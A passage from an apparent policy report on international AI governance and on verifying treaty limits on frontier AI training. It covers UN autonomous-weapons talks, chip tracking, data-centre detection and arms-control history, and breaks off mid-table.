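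According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), the agreement aims to promote cooperation and make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". The article mentions no limit on training, no inspections and no penalties. Hajdari adds that China is staffing the organisation from its own ministries, and that observers see it as a deliberate attempt to create a separate, Chinese-led system of AI governance.

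The organisation could still be useful for safety. China already requires AI models to pass government reviews before release, although Hajdari notes that the rules do not cover changes made to a model afterwards. If members also required reviews, with serious tests for dangerous abilities, the rules would reach Chinese and Russian developers that no Western-led body can reach. But China is unlikely to let an organisation that it hosts and staffs hold back Chinese companies, so the tests would probably follow what Beijing had already decided to do.

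### The talks on autonomous weapons

The longest-running negotiations concern autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person approving each strike. Governments have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The convention restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, through separate protocols. Its parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

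In the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough, support for action has been overwhelming.

| Resolution | For | Against | Abstaining | Which of the five voted against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Russia |
| Autonomous weapons, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Russia and the United States |
| Military AI, December 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 | Russia and the United States |
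| AI in nuclear command, December 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 | Russia and the United States |
| Autonomous weapons, October 2026 (committee vote) | 163 | 5 | 9 | Russia and the United States |

The figures for 2024 come from Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025). Those for 2025 come from the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) and the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), and those for 2026 come from The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. General Assembly resolutions like these are not binding, which makes them easier to vote for.

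The vote on nuclear command is the most surprising. The resolution demanded that people keep control of the systems that command nuclear weapons, a principle very similar to one Biden and Xi had affirmed in Lima a year earlier. Britain and France also voted against the resolution. It went further than the Lima statement by covering communications systems as well as the decision to launch, and by treating human control as a step towards abolishing nuclear weapons. Some of the nine opponents may have objected to those additions. Even so, a nuclear power may accept a principle in private talks but refuse to let other countries demand it.

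Negotiators made some progress in 2026. On 4 September a group of government experts adopted its final report by consensus, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript. The report describes what an autonomous weapon is and affirms that the law of war requires human judgement and control. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) explains that, to get Russia and the United States to agree, the group dropped all references to the design and development of weapons, and to whether their behaviour is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. These parts could have slowed the military contest most, because a rule about design takes effect before an army has the weapon.

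The convention's review conference, held every five years, then had to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria, Mexico and New Zealand, proposed that it should. The United States wanted a five-year process leading to non-binding guidelines, while the Red Cross wanted binding rules within a year. Russia halted the conference on its first day, 16 November, by objecting to observers such as the European Union taking part. No other country supported Russia's objection, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*.

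The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that government experts will spend the next two years developing an "instrument" and will recommend whether it should be legally binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the text uses a weaker word than "negotiate" because some delegations refused to accept that term. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement. Future of Life Institute chair Max Tegmark said in Alabama Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) that states had merely agreed to keep talking for a 14th year.

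Tegmark's description is more accurate for now. The experts now have a common text to work from, and their task is to develop a whole instrument instead of only its elements. But Russia can block the final version, as it blocked the agenda. Even if the experts succeed in 2028, Russia will have had at least another year to put AI into the drones and cheap missiles it plans for 2027.

Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of a Guardian report, lists Japan and South Korea among the arms-developing countries that preferred a non-binding agreement to a treaty. China, by contrast, was open to a new protocol, although it had abstained in New York the month before. The summary also lists France and Germany with Japan and South Korea, but IBTimes UK counts France and Germany among the countries that want binding rules, so their positions are less certain. Countries do not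 divide neatly into great powers and everyone else over autonomous weapons, since a middle power close to North Korea or China may want these weapons as much as the United States does.

### REAIM, the Hiroshima process and the safety institutes

South Korea and the Netherlands founded the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, or REAIM, to discuss military AI without the consensus rule. The United States and China endorsed the first declaration, at The Hague in 2023. At Seoul in 2024, 61 countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, endorsed a more detailed one, but China did not. In February 2026, at A Coruña in Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, including South Korea. The United States and China declined. The organisers left out Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine.

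The summits have therefore lost support from the two most important countries as the summit declarations have become more specific. The summits have also influenced the UN, because South Korea and the Netherlands first brought the resolution on military AI to the General Assembly in 2024. China, Japan and South Korea neither voted against the 2025 version nor abstained.

Japan's main contribution is the Hiroshima AI Process, which it started in 2023 when it chaired the G7, a group of seven rich democracies. In a voluntary code, the G7 asks developers to test for serious risks, report incidents and describe what their models can and cannot do. South Korea belongs to a wider group of countries that support the process, but China and Russia do not take part. Since 2025 companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have filed public reports on how they follow the code. Nobody checks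 the reports, but outsiders can compare them with a company's later behaviour.

The network of AI safety institutes does the most technical work. It began in 2024 with members from nine countries and the European Union, including the United States, Japan and South Korea. In a joint exercise led by Japan and Singapore, the institutes tested two open-weight models in ten languages and found that safeguards were often somewhat weaker in languages other than English. China is not a member, but foreign institutes can test Chinese open-weight models without its permission, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3. The institutes cannot stop a model's release. In December 2025, the network changed its name to emphasise measurement instead of safety.

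### What Japan and South Korea could do

South Korea is better placed than Japan to host talks, because Japan is still quarrelling with China over Taiwan. It already had some success at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies promised to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. China's Zhipu signed alongside OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. There is no penalty for breaking the promise, but it shows that a middle power can get American and Chinese developers to accept the same text.

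Both countries could also set shared testing standards through the network of institutes. If Japan, South Korea, Britain and the European Union each required a month of tests, one after the other, before a company could release a model, they would delay the release by four months. If the four accepted each other's results, the delay would be one month. Companies would find the shared standard much easier to accept, but it would slow them less, so shared testing is mainly a way to make the race safer.

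Japan and South Korea could slow the race by selling chip-making materials and high-bandwidth memory only for processors whose eventual users accept agreed safety tests. But South Korea's SK hynix sells memory to Nvidia, which sells processors to cloud companies, which rent them to developers, so each company in the chain would have to pass the condition on. The two countries would also have to act together, since Japan's materials go into South Korea's memory chips.

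The political obstacles are even greater. American rules already keep the best South Korean memory out of China, so a new condition on supply would mainly affect American companies. Seoul and Tokyo would be pressuring the country whose troops defend them, and Washington could respond with tariffs or by withholding Nvidia's chips. South Korea and Japan have so far used their position in the opposite way, by joining Pax Silica. They would probably make supply conditional only after a very serious accident, or if Washington asked them to.

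### A coalition that controls access to its markets

Countries that make no chip components could use access to their markets instead. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants every country to adopt four measures. Governments would license AI systems before development and again before release, make companies liable for serious harm and their executives criminally liable, halt work on recursive self-improvement, and ban companies that fail basic safety requirements from their markets. Most countries host no frontier developers, so the market ban is the only one of these measures that would give them much influence over those developers.

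One small country would achieve little by excluding OpenAI from its market, but a large group might achieve a good deal. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said in July that countries acting together could shape the rules before all 193 members agreed, according to Donmez. The 22 countries that signed September's declaration would be a natural starting point, though they have not jointly proposed market exclusion.

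A developer has a financial reason to obey a coalition's rules if losing access to the members' markets would reduce its revenue more than obeying would. Suppose that obeying would delay the developer's models and lose it 20 percent of its revenue to a rival that ignored the rules. The coalition's members would then have to provide more than 20 percent of the developer's revenue. If the coalition also shut out the rival, the rival could take customers only outside the coalition, and the threshold would fall to about 17 percent.

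The proposal assumes that developers are racing for customers. Some of them certainly are, and a company that needs foreign sales to pay for its data centres cannot easily give up those sales. But a company or government that expects superintelligence to bring lasting power would willingly lose a fifth of its revenue to build it first. Market exclusion therefore works best against ordinary commercial haste and is least effective in the last stage of a race to superintelligence.

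Open-weight models are another weakness, because a coalition that can block a paid American service cannot block a Chinese model that customers run on their own machines. If customers replaced Claude with Kimi, the coalition would have weakened the leader and helped its closest competitor. It could limit this by forbidding the use of unlicensed models in banks, hospitals and public offices, which are easier to police than private users.

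A developer could also sell the coalition an older, licensed model while building a more powerful one at home. To prevent that, a licence would have to cover everything the company does, and the coalition would need inspectors in California or Hangzhou. No American or Chinese government has offered to admit them.

### American opposition

The United States opposes global regulation even when it is very weak. The 2025 resolution on military AI did little more than arrange informal discussions in Geneva, yet American diplomats said it risked creating "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology", according to the Arms Control Association. They objected to where the process might lead, so a weaker resolution would probably not win their support.

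Supporters of wider institutions can reply that the American government is not the only American actor. Altman and Amodei asked the Security Council for common testing standards, and their companies already report under the Hiroshima code. American diplomats have also been more flexible than their president. Antena 3 reports that negotiators in Geneva accused Russia of acting in bad faith but said the Americans had sought a compromise. The United States accepted a mandate that allows for a binding protocol, although it could still refuse one in 2028.

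These replies are a good reason to keep the institutions going until American policy changes. They are much weaker evidence that the institutions can restrain the United States before then, and the next presidential term does not begin until January 2029.

### Rival institutions

China's organisation and the Western-led bodies may also divide countries into separate camps. Philippe Metzger, head of the International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets technical standards, told Stokel-Walker that consensus had become much harder to reach in a more fragmented world. Incompatible tests would do the most damage. If a model could pass in Shanghai and fail in Tokyo, each side would call the other's standard political, and a US-China agreement on dangerous abilities would have no common measure.

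The camps still overlap, however. Brazil helped found China's organisation and also joined Austria and Ireland in proposing a treaty on autonomous weapons. Guterres attended the signing in Shanghai. China signed the Bletchley Declaration, the first international statement on AI safety, in 2023. Hajdari notes that it has also co-sponsored a UN resolution on the subject. Countries that belong to both groups could pass test methods and incident reports between them.

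A greater danger is that the two camps will compete for members by asking little of them. A government can choose between training places and open models from China and chips from the United States, and neither offer requires it to slow AI development. This competition may spread the benefits of AI more fairly, but it gives both countries a reason to avoid strict rules.

### The veto

Consensus is a demanding rule for 128 parties. If each party had a 99 percent chance of accepting a text, independently of the others, the chance that all would accept it would be about 28 percent. Human Rights Watch says that India, Israel, Russia and the United States have repeatedly used the rule to block a treaty on autonomous weapons. Defenders of the rule can answer that it keeps the countries with the weapons in the negotiations, and that a treaty would mean little without them.

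A majority may be able to get around part of the veto. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, points to Article 8 of the convention, under which any party can propose a new protocol. If at least 65 parties agree, the secretary-general must call a negotiating conference that is open to every state. By September, 70 parties had expressed support for negotiations. But the convention requires such a conference to adopt a protocol in the same way that states adopted the original treaty, which was by consensus. Russia could not easily prevent the conference, but it would certainly argue that it could block the adoption of a protocol.

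States could instead write a treaty outside the convention, as they did for cluster munitions in 2008. Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) reports that some observers and former military officials want governments to prepare for this. No single country could block such a treaty, but Russia and the United States would almost certainly refuse to sign it. Japan and South Korea might refuse too, since they already oppose binding rules and each faces a well-armed neighbour that the treaty might not cover.

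## Whether secret violations could be found in time

Supporters and opponents of limits on frontier AI disagree most sharply about cheating. An agreement holds only if each country can find a violation and respond before the violator gains a decisive lead. Suppose a secret project needs eight months to gain such a lead, and a rival needs two months to respond. The rival must find the project in less than six months, or the agreement fails.

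Opponents doubt that anyone would find a secret project that quickly. Supporters reply that frontier training needs tens of thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the task into three parts: preventing the misuse of declared chips, tracking new ones, and finding hidden ones. They think the third is the most likely to fail.

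### The main methods

| Method | What it can reveal | What a violator could still do | Available now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Large cooling equipment and heat | Use small or underground sites | Yes |
| Electricity records | Large, steady power use | Generate its own power | Yes, if utilities cooperate |
| Production and sales records | Who bought new chips | Resell them through shell companies | In part |
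| Location checks on chips | Chips that have left their declared place | Misuse chips where they are | Not yet required by US law |
| Workload records | Forbidden training at a declared site | Train at an undeclared site | Mostly in development |
| Inspections | Hidden rooms and altered equipment | Move chips or refuse entry | Only with an agreement |
| Whistleblowers and intelligence | Secret projects of any size | Keep the staff few and isolated | Yes |

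### Finding data centres

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a large data centre needs cooling equipment that analysts can recognise from above. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs a row of tall cooling towers, which look out of place beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. Smaller sites are much easier to disguise. The last column below assumes that the chips run at 40 percent of their peak speed and uses Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5.

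| H100s at the site | Power | Visible signs | Time to train a model like GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 to 130 MW | Very large cooling plant | 19 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers on a small building | 6 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 5 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | None, since it fits in a 12-metre container | 52 years |

This is fairly encouraging for supporters, because the easiest sites to hide are too slow for frontier training. But the advantage may not last. If the computing needed for a given capability keeps falling by two-thirds a year, then two years from now the five-year run on 1,000 chips would take about seven months. A site of that size could also take only a few weeks to exceed the draft treaty's limit on training.

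The evidence that analysts can spot a 10-megawatt site is thin. In the only study, a program that sorts satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size, but nobody was trying to hide any of them. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, though they expect a site near the top of that range to be hard to hide. Intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers.

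Electricity records have a similar weakness, because aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also use a lot of power around the clock. A government could also avoid the grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts, enough for 100,000 H100s. It also reports that the work chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. At that rate, after five years, a violator with the newest chips could match the computing power of a 130-megawatt site using about 12 megawatts.

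False alarms are also a problem. Suppose analysts screen 20,000 small data centres with a method that wrongly flags 1 percent of them. They would have to investigate about 200 compliant sites to find perhaps one violation. Images and electricity records are therefore mainly useful for deciding where to look, so an agreement would have to let inspectors in. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* likewise recommends satellite images as one method among several.

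A violator might train a model across many small linked sites instead of at a large one. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, say the growing success of such decentralised training is a challenge for inspectors. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* treats it as a smaller concern, because the largest successful run of this kind reached only about 0.1 percent of frontier scale. This is reassuring for now, but developers have had little reason to train this way while they could build large data centres, and an agreement would give a violator a strong reason to do so.

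### Counting chips

New chips are the easiest to track because so few companies make them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that the tracking the draft treaty requires is feasible, and that nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today.

Existing chips are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them, but has identified the buildings for only 15 percent of the total. They expect that about a million chips, or 5 percent of the stock, will still have no known owner after further research. Plan A would leave 1.5 percent untracked, but that figure depends on help from both governments. Astral Codex Ten explains that investigators could then use customer records from Nvidia and TSMC instead of relying on public sources.

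Sales records become much less useful once a buyer resells the chips illegally. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had taken the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s to China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's AI compute. Indictments and press investigations directly support nearly 300,000, so more than half of the middle estimate is an inference about undocumented smuggling.

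Trade records reveal only a small part of this traffic. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. Together they were worth $13.4 million, enough to buy only about 430 H100s at 2025 prices. The US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS, gives companies a list of warning signs that a customer may be diverting chips, but it relies on sellers to notice them and refuse the sale.

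An agreement would make the search easier, because Beijing would have to declare its chips instead of helping to conceal them. It would have to admit to chips that Chinese companies had obtained illegally, so the agreement would probably need an amnesty. Without an amnesty, China might declare only its legal chips and begin the pause with 660,000 hidden H100s, enough for six sites of the largest size in the table.

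Location checks could help with chips made from now on. A server at a known place sends a chip a signal and times the answer. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within ten milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away, since the signal has to go there and back. That is precise enough to show that a chip sold to Malaysia is not in Beijing, but not to show which building it is in. A chip that stopped answering would arouse suspicion, but inspectors would still have to find it.

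### Checking declared data centres

Inspectors at a declared site need to know what the chips are doing without learning military or commercial secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) suggests this could be possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. In one scheme it describes, each data centre would install simple devices that record what its chips do. The two sides would then analyse the records in a shared data centre that they had built together and both inspected.

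The analysis would rely on privacy-preserving computation. Lawfare explains that one party can run an agreed program on its private data and prove to another that the result is genuine, revealing only the result. An American company could use this to prove to Chinese inspectors that it trained a model within the limits, without showing them the model.

Inspectors could also check a declared training run by repeating parts of it. The developer would save copies of the model at regular intervals, and inspectors would rerun the declared code for a random sample of these intervals and compare the results with the saved copies. If 1 percent of the intervals were false, checking 300 of them would give a 95 percent chance of catching at least one. However, this method can't catch a run that the developer never declared.

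Simpler equipment would support these checks. During training, large groups of chips must constantly exchange data, so devices on the network cables can help distinguish training from ordinary use. Cameras can show whether anyone tampers with the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also suggests checking new data centres for hidden rooms and asking suppliers of other specialised equipment where they sent it.

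Much of the verification technology is unfinished. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, written by a developer of such tools, says that companies and governments still have to choose which claims matter most, for example that a data centre runs only a model that has passed certain tests. This gap is less dangerous than it sounds, because inspectors could ask for a site's power to be cut if they could not verify what it was doing. That would be expensive but would require no new technology.

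### Insiders and intelligence

People are the best source of information on projects that leave few physical signs, but the chance that someone talks depends heavily on how many know. If each person on a secret project has a 0.1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year is 63 percent with 1,000 people and 5 percent with 50.

Governments could raise those odds by paying and protecting whistleblowers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) recommends copying an American programme for reporting financial crime, which gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. It also recommends offering asylum to a whistleblower's family. That would matter most in China and Russia, where reporting a secret state project could lead to prison.

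The methods work best together. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six layers: security features on chips, devices on network cables, other sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. If each layer independently had a 30 percent chance of catching a violation within a year, together they would have an 88 percent chance. But whistleblowers, interviews and spies all depend on the same few insiders. If those three layers succeeded or failed together, the chance would fall to 76 percent.

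### How long a rival has to respond

A detection rate means little without knowing how much time there is to detect a violation. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leader and a follower, which correspond roughly to the United States and China. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, takes several of his figures from the AI Futures Project, which wrote Plan A. The follower starts six months behind but would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped. It needs the extra time because copying closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month. Copying therefore helps less as the gap shrinks, and the follower has to close the rest mostly through its own research.

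The pause freezes both countries' models but not their supply of chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed grows with the square root of compute. A secret project that began two years into the pause would therefore have 16 times as much compute as one that began on the first day, and could do research four times as fast. The gap between the countries' models would be the same, but the country behind could close it in less than half the time.

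| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Violations found per month, on average, to deter cheating | Does the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | No |

The last column depends on what monitoring costs. In Gan's example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the agreement and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if its rival does not respond in time. If the rival does respond in time, the race restarts and the cheater gets 1.0.

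1. If *q* is the chance of getting caught in time, cheating is worth 3.2(1 − *q*) + 1.0*q*, or 3.2 − 2.2*q*. Keeping the agreement is at least as good when *q* is 0.32 or more.
2. Findings arrive at random, at an average rate of *m* a month, so the chance of at least one within *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). For that to reach 0.32, *mw* must be at least 0.383.
3. Monitoring costs each country 27*m*. The agreement is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will pay for a rate above 1.5/27, or 0.0556 a month.

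Dividing 0.383 by 0.0556 gives 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. If a country has less time than this to respond, the agreement is not worth the monitoring needed to deter cheating. The follower's catch-up time falls below 6.89 months 18.9 months into the pause, and the agreement is no longer worthwhile from then on.

### What this means for Plan A

Gan's test for Plan A is whether the time to respond would stay above the critical window throughout the plan's five-year pause. With his basic figures, it would not. Extended to month 60, his equations give the follower a catch-up time of only about one month. The comparison is rough because Gan's pause starts at an earlier stage of AI development than Plan A's.

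Having both countries also do the same verified safety research would extend the agreement to month 25.5, because keeping it would be worth more. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend it to month 31.8, while doubling that cost would rule it out from the start. A two-month delay in responding would end it earlier, at month 10.9.

The result depends most on the cost of monitoring and the growth of compute. Gan chose the monitoring cost for illustration and says no evidence guides some of the values behind the payoffs. Month 18.9 is therefore not a forecast of how long a treaty would last.

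Gan assumes that the follower can run its whole research programme in secret, with a share of the new chips its country acquires. But if inspectors tracked new chips well, a secret project would have only the chips hidden before the pause began. Suppose China hid a third of its compute, roughly the share that Epoch AI thinks smugglers supplied, and could not add to it. Gan's equations then give a catch-up time of about 19 months, whether the project starts on the first day of the pause or in its fifth year. That is far longer than the critical window, so in his model the agreement could last.

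Tracking new chips may therefore matter more than finding every old one. Tracking would not prevent an open breakout, in which a country expelled the inspectors and used all its declared chips. In *Additional research for Plan A*, a member of the AI Futures Project acknowledges the criticism that a growing stock of restrained chips is "dry tinder" if the rules collapse. Everyone would notice the breakout at once, so a rival would not need to spend time searching for it, but it would need to be able to restart its own programme within weeks.

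How quickly the United States must detect violations also depends on what counts as a decisive lead. Gan assumes that a country loses once its rival passes the frozen frontier. Yet in his simulation, a leader that waited out a full 36-month pause while the follower cheated would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists. If only that milestone is decisive, a Chinese breakout would fail and the United States could tolerate much slower detection, but not if a temporary lead is enough to win a cyberwar.

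More worryingly, Gan's example requires only a 32 percent chance of catching a violation in time, which is enough to make cheating unprofitable on average. A government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three, and few presidents would accept that risk. Raising the chance of timely detection to 90 percent would cost about 5.2 even on the first day, more than three times what the agreement is worth in the example. Monitoring would therefore have to become much cheaper before an agreement could give real assurance.

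Finally, a country must be willing to respond when it finds cheating. Gan shows that if racing seems dangerous enough, the cheated country may prefer to stay paused, so its threat to restart is hard to believe. With the high risks in the AI Futures Project's scenario, his agreement holds only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Greater fear of AI makes governments want an agreement more, but it also makes them less able to enforce one by threatening to race.

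### Verifying limits on research

A long halt would probably also have to restrict research into better algorithms, and this would be much harder to check than limits on large training runs. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had made about half of those innovations using fewer than eight H100 chips. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

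Many ideas that work in small experiments fail at a larger scale, so a violator would have to test its ideas on big clusters, most of which inspectors would be watching. Scher therefore suggests checking every training run on monitored chips for methods that nobody had published before the halt. A secret team could still discover a new method, but would find it difficult to use. This check would fail if the violator had a large hidden data centre.

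Scher lists 28 possible ways to detect violations, including interviews, undercover operations and full-time auditors inside AI companies. American regulators have stationed similar inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. AI could also review companies' code and alert a person only when it found something suspicious. He thinks whistleblowers and intelligence would work best against secret projects, and automated review against declared companies. Automated review is not ready, because a company might trick the reviewing AI or hide some of its code. Tests of new models could help too, since an unexplained jump in ability would suggest that someone had broken the rules.

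A legal ban could slow progress a great deal even if enforcement were imperfect. Few people have the skills to advance the frontier, and most of them would not risk prison. Scher guesses that a ban would cut research effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its present level. If progress were proportional to effort, ten years of illegal research at 10 percent would achieve about as much as one year at the present level. Both the guess and the assumption are very uncertain.

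AI that can do research by itself would undermine much of this. A violator would need only hidden chips and a copy of a capable model, instead of scarce experts who might talk. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem for this reason. Anthropic says its Claude models already lead about a quarter of its AI research, under human supervision, so whistleblowers may become less useful well before any agreement exists.

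### Inspection in the five countries

The United States would be easier to watch from outside than China. Epoch AI maps the largest American data centres from satellite images and public permits. But 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that Epoch AI may know everything about a building and still not know which company uses the chips inside. The United States also has many times more chips than China, so hiding the same percentage of them would allow a much bigger secret project there. Beijing could reasonably demand stricter checks in the United States than Washington would need in China.

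China would be harder to inspect. It publishes less, foreign aircraft cannot fly over it without permission, and smuggled chips don't appear in legitimate sales records. Inspectors would also have to work inside Chinese factories, because American and Taiwanese records do not cover Huawei's chips. Scher and colleagues expect each government to run its own checks as well as joint ones, which seems necessary because neither would trust an inspector chosen by the other.

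Russia has few AI chips, and Ukraine's strikes showed how easily an enemy can identify the main sites. A large secret project there would need hardware from abroad, most likely from China. The main difficulty is military AI. Harack and colleagues expect severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons. Satellites cannot show whether a person approved a strike. An inspector would have to examine the software in a drone, and its owner could change that software the next day.

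Japan and South Korea should be the easiest to inspect, because they have independent courts, a free press and relatively few large clusters. They could also help catch cheating elsewhere. An H100 uses five stacks of high-bandwidth memory. If memory makers had shipped five million stacks for that chip and owners had declared only 900,000 chips, memory for 100,000 chips would be unaccounted for. Spare parts and faulty chips would explain some of the difference, so the count would narrow the search without proving that anyone had cheated.

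Hidden compute in a third country could weaken all these checks. China or the United States could open every data centre at home to inspection and still train models abroad through a company whose owners are hard to identify. C4ADS reports that Megaspeed, the Singapore company under suspicion in Washington, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, and that its ultimate owners may have ties to China. At 2025 prices, that would buy about 147,000 H100s, enough to train a model like GPT-5 in about two weeks. A violator could use the same kind of ownership to conceal its training, though Megaspeed's imports don't show that it trained anything for China.

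An agreement could still work despite an existing stock of chips abroad. In Gan's equations, doubling the hidden compute from a third to two-thirds of China's starting total shortens the catch-up time only from about 19 months to 17. A country that kept importing new chips outside the agreement would be more dangerous, because the secret project could grow throughout the pause. An agreement therefore has to cover every country that can buy AI chips in large numbers, or ban sales to those that refuse inspection.

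### Trials that could settle the dispute

Governments could test most of these claims before signing anything, most directly through a search exercise. Japan and South Korea, for example, could each set up several disguised sites with between 100 and 10,000 chips for a team from the other country to find. If the team usually found the larger sites within three months, that would be good evidence that a limit on training could be enforced. If it still hadn't found them after seven months, the opponents would probably be right, judging by Gan's example. Searching a friendly country would probably be easier than searching China, so a failed exercise would be stronger evidence than a successful one.

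A full count of chips would help as much. Nvidia, Huawei, TSMC and the memory makers could give their production figures to a neutral body, which would compare them with the chips declared at data centres. If the number of chips unaccounted for fell from a million to 100,000, a large secret project would be much less plausible.

The United States and China could also test monitoring equipment at one data centre each, using older models with no secrets worth stealing. They would learn how often the equipment raised false alarms, what it revealed by accident and how much it cost, which is the most important number in Gan's model. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures. It notes that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated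 AI research through international coordination.

The hardest question to settle is how far research can get with few chips. A developer could give one team eight H100s for six months, then test its best ideas on a frontier cluster. If most ideas failed at that scale, control of large data centres might be enough. If several produced large gains, a long halt would require inspectors to find clusters small enough to fit in a cupboard, and nobody yet knows how.

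## What past arms control shows about rivals limiting themselves

Governments have worried about secret violations of arms agreements before. They dealt with the problem for battleships and long-range missiles, but not for military aircraft, germ weapons or anti-satellite weapons. The reasons for this difference are more useful for understanding AI than the fact that arms control has sometimes worked.

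### Why enemies cooperate, and why they seldom do

In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), the American strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin argued that countries could cooperate on arms while remaining enemies. Arms Control Wonk's *Heroes of Arms Control* (2019) lists the three interests they thought enemies share: avoiding a war that neither wants, reducing the costs and risks of arming, and limiting the violence if war comes. They thought restraint could be tacit as well as written, and that it should serve the same aims as military strategy. Jervis points out in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* that this was a bold claim, because they saw common interests in military policy, where the conflict had seemed sharpest.

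The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, doubts that hostile states will limit weapons they need for their political goals. It also says the United States tends to overlook violations to preserve an agreement.

Arms control is rare even when both sides would gain from it. Fear of cheating seems to explain this, but a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states refuse because inspectors learn too much. A simplified version of their model, with invented numbers, shows how this can rule out an agreement:

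1. In each period, secret work costs a state 1 and has a 10 percent chance of producing a weapon worth 60 to it. Cheating therefore brings 5 on average, before any punishment.
2. Keeping the agreement brings a reward worth 10. The rival withdraws it if the weapon appears or if it detects the work earlier. If the chance of early detection is *d*, the cheat loses the reward with probability 0.1 + 0.9*d*.
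3. Cheating stops paying when 10(0.1 + 0.9*d*) is at least 5, so *d* must be at least 0.44.
4. If the rival's spies and satellites can achieve that alone, the two can agree without inspections. Otherwise they need inspectors.
5. Inspectors also discover where the state is weak. If that knowledge is worth more than 10 to the rival, the rival gains by breaking the agreement and using it, so the state keeps the inspectors out.

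Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but it went on obstructing inspectors. The office that hid the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003. An AI inspector turned away from a Chinese data centre could also mistake secrecy for evidence of cheating.

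Gan counts the resources that monitoring uses but leaves out this security risk, so his model probably makes an AI agreement look easier than it would be. A neutral inspector who reports only whether a state complies could reduce the risk, but both sides would have to trust that no spies had joined the inspection team. The CIA reportedly got its people into the UN's inspection teams in Iraq.

The main agreements differ a good deal in how the parties checked them.

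| Agreement | What it limited | How the parties checked | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Battleships and aircraft carriers | Spies and press reports | Lapsed in 1936 after Japan gave notice |
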